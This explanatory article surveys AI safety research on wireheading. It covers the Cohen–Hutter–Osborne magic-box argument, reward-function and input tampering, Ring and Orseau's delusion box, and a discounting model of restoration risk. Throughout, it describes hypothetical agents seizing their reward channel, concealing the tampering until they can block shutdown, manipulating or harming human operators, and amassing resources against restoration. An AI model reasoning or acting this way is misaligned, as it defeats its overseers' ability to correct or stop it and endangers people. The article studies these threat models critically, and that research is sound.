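# Why an AI That Takes Control of Its Own Reward Might Act Against Humanity

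## What does it mean for an agent to take over its own reward?

In AI safety research, wireheading, or seizing the reward, means that an artificial agent takes control of the process that delivers its reward, so that it gets high reward whether or not it does what its designers wanted. The name goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954. They put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that fired the electrode until they forgot to eat and sleep. The rats harmed only themselves, but some theorists argue that a very capable AI system that seized its reward would threaten everyone, because people could take the reward away and the system would have reason to stop them.

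### Reward, discounting and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and its environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image or the state of a game board, and a number called the reward signal. The agent uses the record of past steps to work out which actions bring more reward, and chooses accordingly. Engineers have used this method to build programs that beat people at chess and Go. The designers try to set things up so that the agent gets reward only when it does what they want. As long as this intended setup holds, an agent that gets better at collecting reward also gets better at its job.

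What the agent maximizes is usually a sum over the future. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines it in the standard way:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the further off they are. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, the agent is completely myopic, and only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets γ as a chance of survival, with the agent planning as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives the agent a horizon of about two seconds.

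Small differences in the discount factor γ matter a great deal when it is close to 1. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. Rewards more than a thousand steps away make up less than 0.01 percent of the total when γ = 0.99, but about 90 percent when γ = 0.9999. An agent with the higher γ therefore has a lot to lose if something goes wrong far in the future, and the argument about humanity concerns agents like that one.

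Many tasks also come in separate stretches called episodes, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. Each episode ends, and the next starts afresh. If the agent values only reward within the current episode, it plans no further ahead than the end of that episode, whatever the discount factor.

### The magic box

Reward is a number in theory, but in a real machine it has to pass from a person's judgment or a sensor, through wires and software, to the memory cell that stores it. This physical chain is the reward channel. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) bases an argument on the fact that the channel is part of the same world the agent acts in.

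In their central example, which Cohen and Hutter retold for a general audience in The Conversation, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. The designers therefore don't have to worry about measuring the wrong thing. They point a camera at the box, and the agent receives the number in the camera's image as its reward. The agent should then learn to make the world better.

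But the agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, since nobody can give it a complete model of the real world. After a while, it has two possible explanations. Reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number in front of the camera. Both explanations fit everything the agent has observed, because the two numbers have always been the same. The agent can tell which is right with a simple experiment. It puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and the reward matches the number on the paper. This rules out the box explanation, so the actions that maximize expected reward are now those that control what the camera reads.

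The result of this experiment was almost inevitable. The reward is whatever arrives at the agent's end of the channel, so any test in which the box and the camera differ will favour the camera. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the more general claim that their idealized agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The designers send a large reward to signal that something in the world pleased them. The agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward itself, and no later observation can refute that.

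In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen responded to two natural fixes. One is to tell the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen answered that nobody had a convincing way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing actions. That answer is somewhat dated, since language models now follow written instructions well, but developers get them to do so partly by training on reward, so the reward channel is still there. The other fix is to show the agent the paper trick during training and mark it as not counting. The mark has to reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. Then a slightly longer explanation, "reward is what the camera reads while nobody presses the button", fits all the data again. Cohen left open whether designers could add enough such complications that the agent would never consider the camera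 explanation, in which case the argument would fail.

### The six assumptions

The paper's conclusion rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restated one by one in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including hypotheses about where reward comes from, at least as well as a human does.
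2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so recognizes when a piece of information is worth what it costs to get.
3. It has no strong built-in leaning towards the intended explanation of its reward (the box) and against the physical one (the camera).
4. Some experiment can tell the two explanations apart, and it costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it.
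6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in a contest, if winning is possible at all.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to use the piece of paper and adopt a policy of optimizing what the camera sees. Assumption 5 is that the agent's possible actions include a way to take control of the reward channel and keep it. Together, these five assumptions imply that the agent will intervene in its reward. Assumption 6 is needed only to argue for catastrophe, where the agent's control of the channel brings it into competition with people.

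In Cohen's essay, a "sufficiently advanced" agent is one that could take over the world if it wanted to, which makes the sixth assumption close to true by definition. Cohen does not expect a human-level system to pose this danger, except by helping to build more advanced ones.

Cohen also describes agents that would avoid each of the middle assumptions. An agent that has only ever played chess would violate the third, because "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much simpler idea than "a computer on Earth simulates chess and a memory cell records the wins". A myopic agent casts doubt on the fourth, since an experiment takes up a larger share of the short future it considers. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that avoids the second, and another that would avoid the fifth by working with its human operator inside a sealed room until the episode ends. He doubts that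 developers will choose such designs without a special reason. His odds, which he deliberately tilted towards optimism, gave a 40 percent chance that the second assumption would fail for at least 40 percent of the very advanced agents that incautious developers run. These odds are one researcher's judgment, not based on data, but they show which parts of the argument its author is least sure of.

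The most basic objection is to the first assumption. Alex Turner, in the post *Reward is not the optimization target*, denied that training on reward produces an agent that pursues reward. One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea gave the example of a dog breeder who keeps picking the best performer from each litter. The breeder gets dogs that perform well, but none of them ever learns that there was a selection. Cohen replied with an agent that faces a long series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must use the first few tries to find out what raises the score and the remaining tries to raise it. An agent with that skill is pursuing reward in any sense that matters, and Cohen sees no reason why it would use the skill only in video games. This seems a good reply for agents that must keep learning new goals on the job. It is weaker for a system whose training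 already covered its tasks, and Cohen grants that a narrowly trained agent can do well without reasoning about where reward comes from.

### Two places to tamper

The piece of paper changed what the software received without changing the software. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a separate problem from tampering with the software itself. In a typical reward process, an agent can tamper with the reward function, which is a program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the information that goes into it.

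Tampering with the reward function means improperly influencing its program or the feedback that trains it. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to give itself the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own. Tampering with the inputs leaves the program intact but feeds it false information. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. A more elaborate version is the "delusion box", which an AI builds around itself and its reward function to control everything that goes in.

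They model both in a small grid where the agent should push diamonds, and no rocks, into a goal area. In the first version, two special tiles set how much a rock and a diamond are worth, and stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In the second version, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's view shows in the goal area, and certain tiles add a fake diamond to that view. The agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal. In both versions, tampering is an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues only because it brings more reward.

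Faking the inputs can deprive an agent of information it needs, while rewriting the program does not. If the agent and the reward function share one camera, an agent that covers the lens can no longer see, and it may need to see to keep the reward coming. Everitt and colleagues note that this reduces the incentive to fake the inputs, unless the reward function has its own camera.

They also argue that better design can remove both incentives. An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function gains nothing from a plan that ends with a different one. An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs about the world, rather than on its latest observation, gains nothing from putting a picture on the lens, because it knows the picture is there. Cohen, a co-author of Hutter's, accepts only part of this in his essay. He considers tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for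 agents that plan with a learned model of the world. If the designers supply the function, the agent doesn't need to model it, and so never represents it as something it could change. He takes input tampering seriously, and holds that the proposed cure works only where the designers can write out a perfect model of the environment by hand. Everitt and colleagues set a weaker condition for unknown environments, which is that observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task and the reward function must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Whether anyone can meet the second requirement in a system that acts in the open world is an unsolved engineering question. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) still mentions the division between reward-function tampering and input tampering in a short review of earlier work on wireheading.

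Both kinds of tampering differ from the more familiar failure in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the system that measures it, as when a game-playing program finds a bug that inflates its score. Choosing a better reward can fix that failure, but it doesn't help against an agent that controls the measurement.

### From a seized reward to a conflict

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof that an agent would prefer seizing its reward to earning it honestly. Suppose that reward lies between 0 and 1, that one action controls the reward channel and always yields 1, and that no honest action yields more than some amount r below 1. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that seizes the reward at every step collects 1/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that works honestly for one step and then behaves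 as well as possible collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive whatever the discount factor, so even an agent that values only immediate reward seizes it.

The proof assumes that the seizing action is available in every state and costs nothing. Nobody in this little world ever takes the channel back. In the real one people might, and from there the argument runs through five links:

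1. **Seizure.** The agent takes control of its reward channel. This fails if training has left the agent pursuing the task itself, or if its design removes the incentive.
2. **Restoration risk.** At each step there remains some chance, written h, that people regain the channel and put the intended setup back. For a myopic agent the loss may lie too far ahead to count.
3. **Resistance.** The agent acts to lower that chance. It might not, if it has no effective means or if a fight would put its reward at greater risk than leaving people alone.
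4. **Resource acquisition.** The agent takes energy and materials to protect the channel. It might stop early, if a modest guard does nearly as well as a vast one.
5. **Victory.** The agent wins the contest that follows. It might lose.

Each link can fail even if the earlier ones hold. An agent could seize control of its reward and be switched off soon afterward, and another could successfully defend its reward channel from a single building. Cohen and Hutter's article covers the later links quickly: the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from "asteroids, cosmic rays, or meddling humans", so it competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

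The links follow the order of the reasoning, but events need not happen in that order. When the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that a clever agent would simply overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, Cohen replied that doing only this would be a poor plan, since people would notice and shut the agent down the next day. He argued that a capable agent would do nothing recognizable as tampering until it could also prevent the shutdown. Cohen also conceded that an agent fully convinced by the box explanation might seek power to make sure that the world stays good. But the box would still register what happened to people. Once the agent aims instead for a high number on the camera, people's welfare has no bearing on its reward, and they matter to it only because they could help keep that number high or threaten it.

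## Who first argued that such an agent would turn on people?

The argument has no single inventor. By 2005 Marcus Hutter had warned in print that an agent that gets its reward from people might manipulate or threaten them. Others went further, at first mostly in talks and online debates, and claimed that it would kill them and take over the reward. In 2011 two researchers worked out part of the reasoning mathematically, and by 2016 a one-sentence version had appeared in mainstream machine-learning research. These people did not all have the same danger in mind, and the danger depends largely on whether the agent needs living people to get its reward.

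### Hutter's remark about teachers

Hutter was writing about AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program. It gives every program that fits what it has seen so far a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. It then picks the action that leads to the most future reward, averaged over all these programs using their weights. Nobody can run AIXI because it is uncomputable, but its definition is exact, so people can argue about what it would do. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety*, a 2014 article, treats such work as exploratory engineering, the study of machines that nobody can build yet.

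Hutter warned in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (pp. 238–239) that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards "by psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers ...". He thought this had "nothing specifically to do with AIXI", because any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them. The warning may be older than the book, since the same passage appears in his article *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), whose title page is dated 17 January 2003.

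Hutter was less worried about AIXI seizing its reward. He wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. But this would probably not help it survive in the long run, so he expected AIXI to avoid it, as most people avoid hard drugs.

Hutter's argument is almost the reverse of the later one. His dangerous agent leaves humans in control of its reward and pressures them, while an agent that seizes the reward seems to destroy itself. The comparison with drugs works only if seizing the reward damages the agent. Drugs ruin a person's health and judgment, but an agent whose reward is stuck at the maximum might still see, plan and charge its own battery. Its interest in long-term survival would then be a reason to seize the reward channel carefully rather than leave it alone.

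Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, seems to have partly accepted the point. He still answered "Likely no" to the question of whether an AIXI robot would hack its reward system, because death would cut its long-term reward short, but he referred readers to a 2011 paper that had argued otherwise. He also asked whether pure reward maximizers would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or friendly. He wrote that many such questions were "essentially unexplored" and that people had to investigate some of them rigorously before releasing such a robot into society.

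### The brick on the reward button

The claim that AIXI would kill people came from the circle around the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI and that later turned to its dangers. The claim is hard to date. One participant in the online debates recalled putting a similar argument to Hutter in 2002 and getting no reply. The same person remembered a later talk by Roko, a writer in that circle, in which AIXI gets rid of all the humans and then "gets a brick, and puts it on the reward button". The brick presses the button in place of people, and nobody is left to remove it.

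Yudkowsky made the claim in writing in 2012, in a reply to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had asked why developers could not build an advanced AI as a tool, like Google Maps, that shows people plans but leaves them to act. Yudkowsky answered that dangerous mathematics can sound harmless when described in English, citing AIXI as an example. He wrote that a specialist who reads the equations sees that the agent will try to gain control of its reward channel. He added that Hutter had realized, after talking with people from the institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button.

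When a reader asked Hutter about this, he denied it, replying, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky said he might have misremembered, but thought it more likely that Hutter had changed his mind and forgotten. He also recalled Hutter responding to the worry by proposing a version of AIXI that discounts the future so steeply that it would stay in its box pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. Carl Shulman, who was also at the institute, remembered overhearing a similar conversation, but with a different AI researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber. Without a record of these conversations, we can't tell who conceded what. In print, Hutter warned of manipulation and threats, but raised killing only as an open question.

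Sceptics wanted mathematics. One wrote that a proof that AIXI would "go evil" would instantly change his opinion of the institute from "dilettantes" to "geniuses", and complained that Yudkowsky had had nine years to produce one. Another commenter answered that such a proof would first need a formal definition of what people want, which is the field's central unsolved problem. This seems to overstate what the proof would need. To prove that an agent kills its operators, one needs a formal description of the operators and their deaths, which is difficult but doesn't require defining everything people value.

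Another participant tried to sketch the argument. AIXI's goal depends only on its input, so if it can rewire that input to show maximum reward, it will. If an asteroid were due to destroy the machine in 2036, the agent would lose its reward, so it would have a rocket built, perhaps by hijacking some factories, to deflect the asteroid, and then go back to receiving maximum reward. If a human planned to unplug the machine in 2013, the agent would have the same reason to stop the human.

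Critics found two gaps in the sketch. Hutter's formalism contains no action called "change the input wires", so it is unclear what AIXI would be choosing. The more serious gap is that AIXI may not understand that it can die. AIXI is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, so none of those worlds can contain it. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* explains that AIXI cannot identify the computer running its code with "me" and would readily destroy that computer in pursuit of reward, although in some circumstances it might learn to defend itself. Yudkowsky knew of this problem and mentioned in the same reply to Karnofsky that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head. AIXI in its pure form is therefore a poor example of an agent that kills to protect itself, and the argument still needed an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

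Shulman granted that nobody had proved what an AIXI built in the real world would do. He pointed instead to some early formal results from a 2011 conference.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau presented the results in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They changed Hutter's model in two steps, first letting the agent control its own inputs and then letting the world overwrite the agent's code.

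Their agent is a generalization of AIXI. Call the record of everything it has seen and done h. Adding an action a gives the record ha, and adding the observation o that follows gives hao. Two equations then define the value v of an action and of a record:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The first equation averages over everything the agent might observe after the action, using the probability ρ that the agent gives to each observation. The second multiplies the utility u of the present moment by a weight w and adds the value of the best next action. The agent always chooses the action with the highest value. For a reward-learning agent, u is the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1. The weight w is 1 for a fixed number of steps ahead and 0 after that, so the agent adds up reward over a fixed window without discounting.

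The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent acts on the world and also writes a small program that the box applies to the incoming observation. At first this program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it to report any observation, including a reward of 1 at every step. Nothing in the outside world can interfere with the program.

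Ring and Orseau then asked how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward per step it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If it uses the box, it can expect at least P(DB) · 1, even if it gets nothing at all when the box turns out not to exist. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1, where the last term generously assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. The first amount exceeds the second when

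P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3, so an agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. With r̄ = 0.9 it has to be about 91 percent sure, so an agent that already does well may wait longer. Both estimates lean towards honesty, so the formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, and it may well switch sooner. However, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as the argument requires. An agent that never discovers the box, or never becomes sure enough of it, may go on working honestly.

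They ran the same test on three other kinds of agent. One that seeks a goal defined by its observations will use the box to produce the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. One built to predict its inputs correctly will feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because its goal is to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. They did not discuss what such an agent might do to people in order to learn more.

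Ring and Orseau also answered Hutter's comparison with drugs. They thought the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents resembled human drug users more closely than the reward-learning agent did, because those two have to blind themselves to achieve their goals. The reward-learning agent needs to fake only its reward, so it can let all its other information through and keep its capacity to reason.

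### From delusion to survival

So far the agent is immortal and has nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code in the world, where events can overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever code is there. They compare the reward-learning agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

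Their main result is that, under certain conditions, the two agents behave identically. The result relies on a very simple special case in which the agent's code can take only two forms, the original and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. The original agent can fake its reward while still receiving all the information it had before, including the true reward. It is also optimal and already knows how its world works, so it has nothing to learn.

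If the original code is intact, the agent sets the box to show 1, so its reward is 1. Conversely, if the reward is 1, the code must be intact, because the simpleton would have produced 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code survives. Since both agents add up their utility over the same window of time, whatever is best for one is best for the other.

The argument requires every possible replacement to bring less reward than the agent does, though that reward need not be 0. If the simpleton produced a steady reward of 0.7, the agent would still do best by remaining intact for as many steps as possible. But if a third program also set the box to 1, the agent would have no reason to mind being replaced by it.

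Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", and they acknowledge that these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Their step from the special case to the real world is even less rigorous. They write that real-world reward-learning agents with access to a delusion box "can, under reasonable circumstances, behave precisely like survival agents", and that it is reasonable to expect the same of agents that are still learning.

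Even if that is right, nobody in the model can take away the box and restore the intended setup, which is the possibility that matters for the argument about humanity. The agent can lose only if something overwrites its code. The model also has no people with their own plans whom the agent could placate or provoke. Nor does a survival agent have to be aggressive. In another of their examples, the world deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it tries a certain action, and eventually the agent never tries that action again. It becomes timid and may miss useful information. They also list hiding and negotiating, alongside eliminating threats, as ways a goal-seeking agent might find safety.

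Orseau was blunter outside the paper. A forum discussion, *Did you check the claim that we have something dangerously unfriendly?*, quotes him as saying that once people can no longer threaten or force the agent, it can pursue its utility "without any consideration for us" and will see us only as tools. One participant then suggested three things the agent might do next: nothing but press its button, build a spaceship and go somewhere with plenty of solar energy to press it in peace, or kill everyone so that nobody could ever shut it down. He thought AIXI would just press its button until it ran out of electricity, because it doesn't know that it can die. He thought an agent that does know this would be more likely to choose the spaceship, because killing everyone would use more resources and be more likely to fail, even though success would make the button safer. Ring and Orseau's survival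 result gives a reason to doubt that an agent that understands its own mortality would just press its button, but it doesn't show whether the agent would leave or kill everyone.

### Replacing people, or altering them

Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value*, from the same 2011 conference, gave a different reason the agent would interfere with people. As *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* summarizes it, AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever parts of their environment produce their rewards. If those parts are human users, the agent will try to replace them with a mechanism that gives reward more reliably. It would have reason to do this even if it did not fear people, because people get tired, change their minds and withhold reward for bad work.

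The same summary credits Dewey with showing that this holds in general, but Hibbard (2014) writes more cautiously in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Dewey discussed the possibility. The cautious wording is safer for any particular machine, because an agent can replace its users only if it has the means and expects to get away with it. It could also replace them without killing them, by letting them leave once the mechanism works, unless they are likely to come back and unplug it. Dewey's own solution was a new class of agents that learn about the right goal from evidence instead of pursuing a high reward.

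Bill Hibbard had spent years defending an AI design of his own before he took up the problem. In 2001 he proposed that AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that this happiness should serve as its reward. He later restated the aim as the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. Yudkowsky used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure, and the best-known form of the objection was that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular algorithm. In a June 2006 mailing-list reply, he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was not demonstrating a general problem.

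Six years later, Hibbard (2012) changed his mind. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he admitted that the AI would maximize its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He called this a case of the general problem that Hutter had described on page 239 of his book and Dewey in his paper. He still considered the argument about smiling faces mistaken, but thought that his admission had made it moot.

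Hibbard's 2014 book illustrates the danger with an agent that earns reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward comes whether or not it helps. Roko's AIXI has no use for people once the brick is in place, but Hibbard's agent needs the person alive because its reward still depends on a human brain. Whether an agent would keep people alive depends on where its designers have put the measurement and how much of the reward channel it can rebuild for itself. Hibbard's example therefore supports the claim that a reward-maximizing agent would interfere with people, but not, by itself, the claim that it would wipe them out.

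### Bostrom's protective infrastructure and the 2016 warning

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named two of these dangers. In perverse instantiation, an AI satisfies the literal wording of its goal in a way its designers would hate. For instance, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. In infrastructure profusion, an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal, and ruins humanity's future as a side effect.

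Bostrom applied the second idea to a machine that has seized its own reward. He argued that such a machine could be dangerous even if, like an addict, it had lost interest in everything else. It could always use more resources to make the reward last longer or to reduce the chance of interruption, so it would keep turning matter into protection. Steve Omohundro had earlier made a similar argument, that most goals give a machine reason to protect itself and acquire resources. In Bostrom's account, people could lose everything even if they were neither the machine's enemies nor part of its reward channel, because they live among materials the machine would use for something else.

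Bostrom's argument goes further than Ring and Orseau's result, since an agent could survive without taking over the world. But he did not calculate how much an extra layer of protection would be worth to the machine, or compare that value with the risk that adding that layer would provoke people.

Two years later, a version of the warning reached many machine-learning researchers through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to discuss accidents in AI systems without relying on extreme scenarios about superintelligence. One of their five problems was reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to get high reward. The last of the six sources they listed was that reward "must be computed somewhere, such as a sensor or a set of transistors". An agent that plays a board game could, in principle,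 tamper with the sensor that counts the score.

They found this especially worrying when a human is part of the loop that delivers reward, because the agent then has an incentive to "coerce or harm them in order to get reward". This is close to what Hutter had written about teachers. It describes harm as a way to get reward, but doesn't cover what the agent would do to people after it had secured the reward for good. They added that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop, which could cause problems in long-running systems. The paper doesn't model when coercion would bring the agent more reward than doing its task honestly.

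The main contribution of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to suggest approaches to try. One was a trip wire: engineers would deliberately leave a weakness in the reward system that an honest agent would not exploit, and stop any agent that did. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. They also proposed turning Ring and Orseau's delusion box into an experiment. In a detailed physics simulation, an agent might learn to bend the light around its own camera, and researchers could look for training methods that keep it working on the real task.

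## Why would an agent that already gets full reward still see people as a threat?

An agent that has seized control of its reward receives the highest possible reward at every step, so it seems to have nothing more to gain. One might expect it to sit idle, like Olds and Milner's rats at their buttons. In that case, its owners would lose a useful machine, but it would pose little threat to anyone else.

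### The case for an idle machine

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach gave this objection its best-known form in a joking tweet, which said that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, points out that Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in a 1971 novel. In Lem's story, a smart machine first works out whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it.

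A longer essay, *The Lebowski Theorem*, turns the joke into a serious argument. An AI clever enough to kill everyone on the way to its goal could also bribe someone to change its source code, or fire gamma rays at its own memory until its reward counter shows the maximum. Either plan is quicker than conquering the world and less likely to fail, so the AI would choose one of them and the catastrophe would never happen. This argument assumes only that the AI prefers the surer way to a high score, not that it is kind.

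Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have answered that an AI would know that a faked counter is not what it wants, and would refuse to fake it. The essay makes the good counterpoint that a machine that understands so well what it "really" means to win at chess should also understand what people really mean by "don't hurt anyone". Their answer also covers only agents that never seize their reward. *What is wireheading*, an introductory article, raises the question of what an agent does after seizing it. The result could be benign if the AI then does nothing more, but dangerous if a powerful AI acts to make sure that nobody stops it.

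### Full reward now and full reward later

An agent that already gets the maximum reward at this step cannot increase it, but the agent chooses its actions by the reward it expects over its whole future. That expected total is below the maximum as long as something might cut the reward off.

Drug addicts often fail to protect their supply because the drug impairs them, but Ring and Orseau had already noted that a self-rewarding agent keeps its ability to reason. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an article about the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, adds the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera sees a smiling human, and that glues a photograph of one over the lens. The agent can still plan as well as before, so it might eliminate anyone who could peel the photograph off.

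Bostrom made the same point about goals that look easy to finish. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives the example of an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made ten, it can still do better by checking that there really are ten, so it never has a reason to stop.

Bach's wording also assumes that the agent avoids effort. One commenter on the Lebowski essay asked, "Are we assuming lazy AI?" People avoid effort because they get tired and have other things to do, but a reward maximizer does so only if someone designs it to. Cohen told Hear This Idea that if such an agent could cut the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so. Designers could subtract a penalty for effort from the reward, but an agent that controls the reward channel can avoid that penalty. They would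 have to put the penalty in the part of the program that chooses actions, where seizing the reward doesn't remove it.

An agent that accepts "good enough" is a more serious exception. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people mostly take the first option that meets their standard instead of looking for the best one. A machine built on the same principle might stop once its reward was, say, 90 percent secure. It would be safer than a maximizer, but the principle wouldn't rule out a violent plan that also met the standard.

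The reply also needs an agent that plans. An agent that only repeats what has brought it reward in the past would not learn to guard the camera, because it has never lived through a restoration and everything it does after the seizure brings the same reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead describe an agent that understands how its computer stores reward and can foresee the results of something it has never tried. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish and grows into a grizzly that realizes it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. The comparison explains the seizure better than what comes after, since a bear eventually has enough fish. To explain the later step, they rely on the agent maximizing the sum of its rewards. The operators may notice the tampering and try to end it, so the best policy for a long-lived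 agent includes stopping them.

### A simple model of restoration risk

A small model illustrates how strong this motive might be, but its numbers are not estimates of any real system.

The agent has seized its reward and gets 1 per step. After each step, people restore the intended setup with probability h, the restoration risk. From then on the agent gets b per step forever, where b lies between 0 and 1. Let V be the value of the agent's position just after the seizure. It gets 1 now. At the next step, which it discounts by γ, it is either in the same position as before, worth V, or back in the intended setup, worth b/(1 − γ):

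V = 1 + γ[(1 − h)V + hb/(1 − γ)]

Solving for V gives

V = [1 + γhb/(1 − γ)] / [1 − γ(1 − h)].

The simplest case is b = 0, in which people switch the agent off and it never gets reward again. The table shows V for three discount factors.

| Restoration risk per step (h) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | 909 | 9,901 |
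| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With γ = 0.999, an agent that faces a one-in-a-thousand risk per step can expect about half the total discounted reward it would get with no risk, even though it already gets full reward at each step. At a risk of one in a hundred, it can expect about a tenth. With γ = 0.9, cutting the risk from 0.001 to 0 adds less than 1 percent, so the agent has almost nothing to gain from acting against people.

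If people put the agent back to work instead of switching it off, it has less to lose. With b = 0.5, γ = 0.999 and h = 0.001, V rises from 500 to about 750. In general, the share of the maximum that the agent loses to restoration risk is

(1 − b) × γh / (1 − γ + γh).

The first factor is the gap between seized and intended reward. If honest work earns 0.95 per step, the agent in the last example loses only 2.5 percent, and if it earns 1, the agent loses nothing. Designers could weaken the motive by rewarding honest work nearly as much as cheating. But the agent has to guess what people will do when they find out. If it expects them to scrap it, the relevant b is 0, no matter how much honest work earned before.

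The second factor depends on how large the restoration risk is relative to the agent's impatience, 1 − γ. It is about a half when the two are equal, and close to zero when people would take much longer to act than the agent's horizon.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also gives an agent zero reward once it is off, and proves that an optimal agent won't choose to be off when staying on is worth more. The proof is about the agent's own choice of action, so it doesn't show that the agent would fight anyone. The choice of zero also matters, because if rewards ran from −1 to 0, an agent that had seized its reward would get 0 per step, and being off would be just as good.

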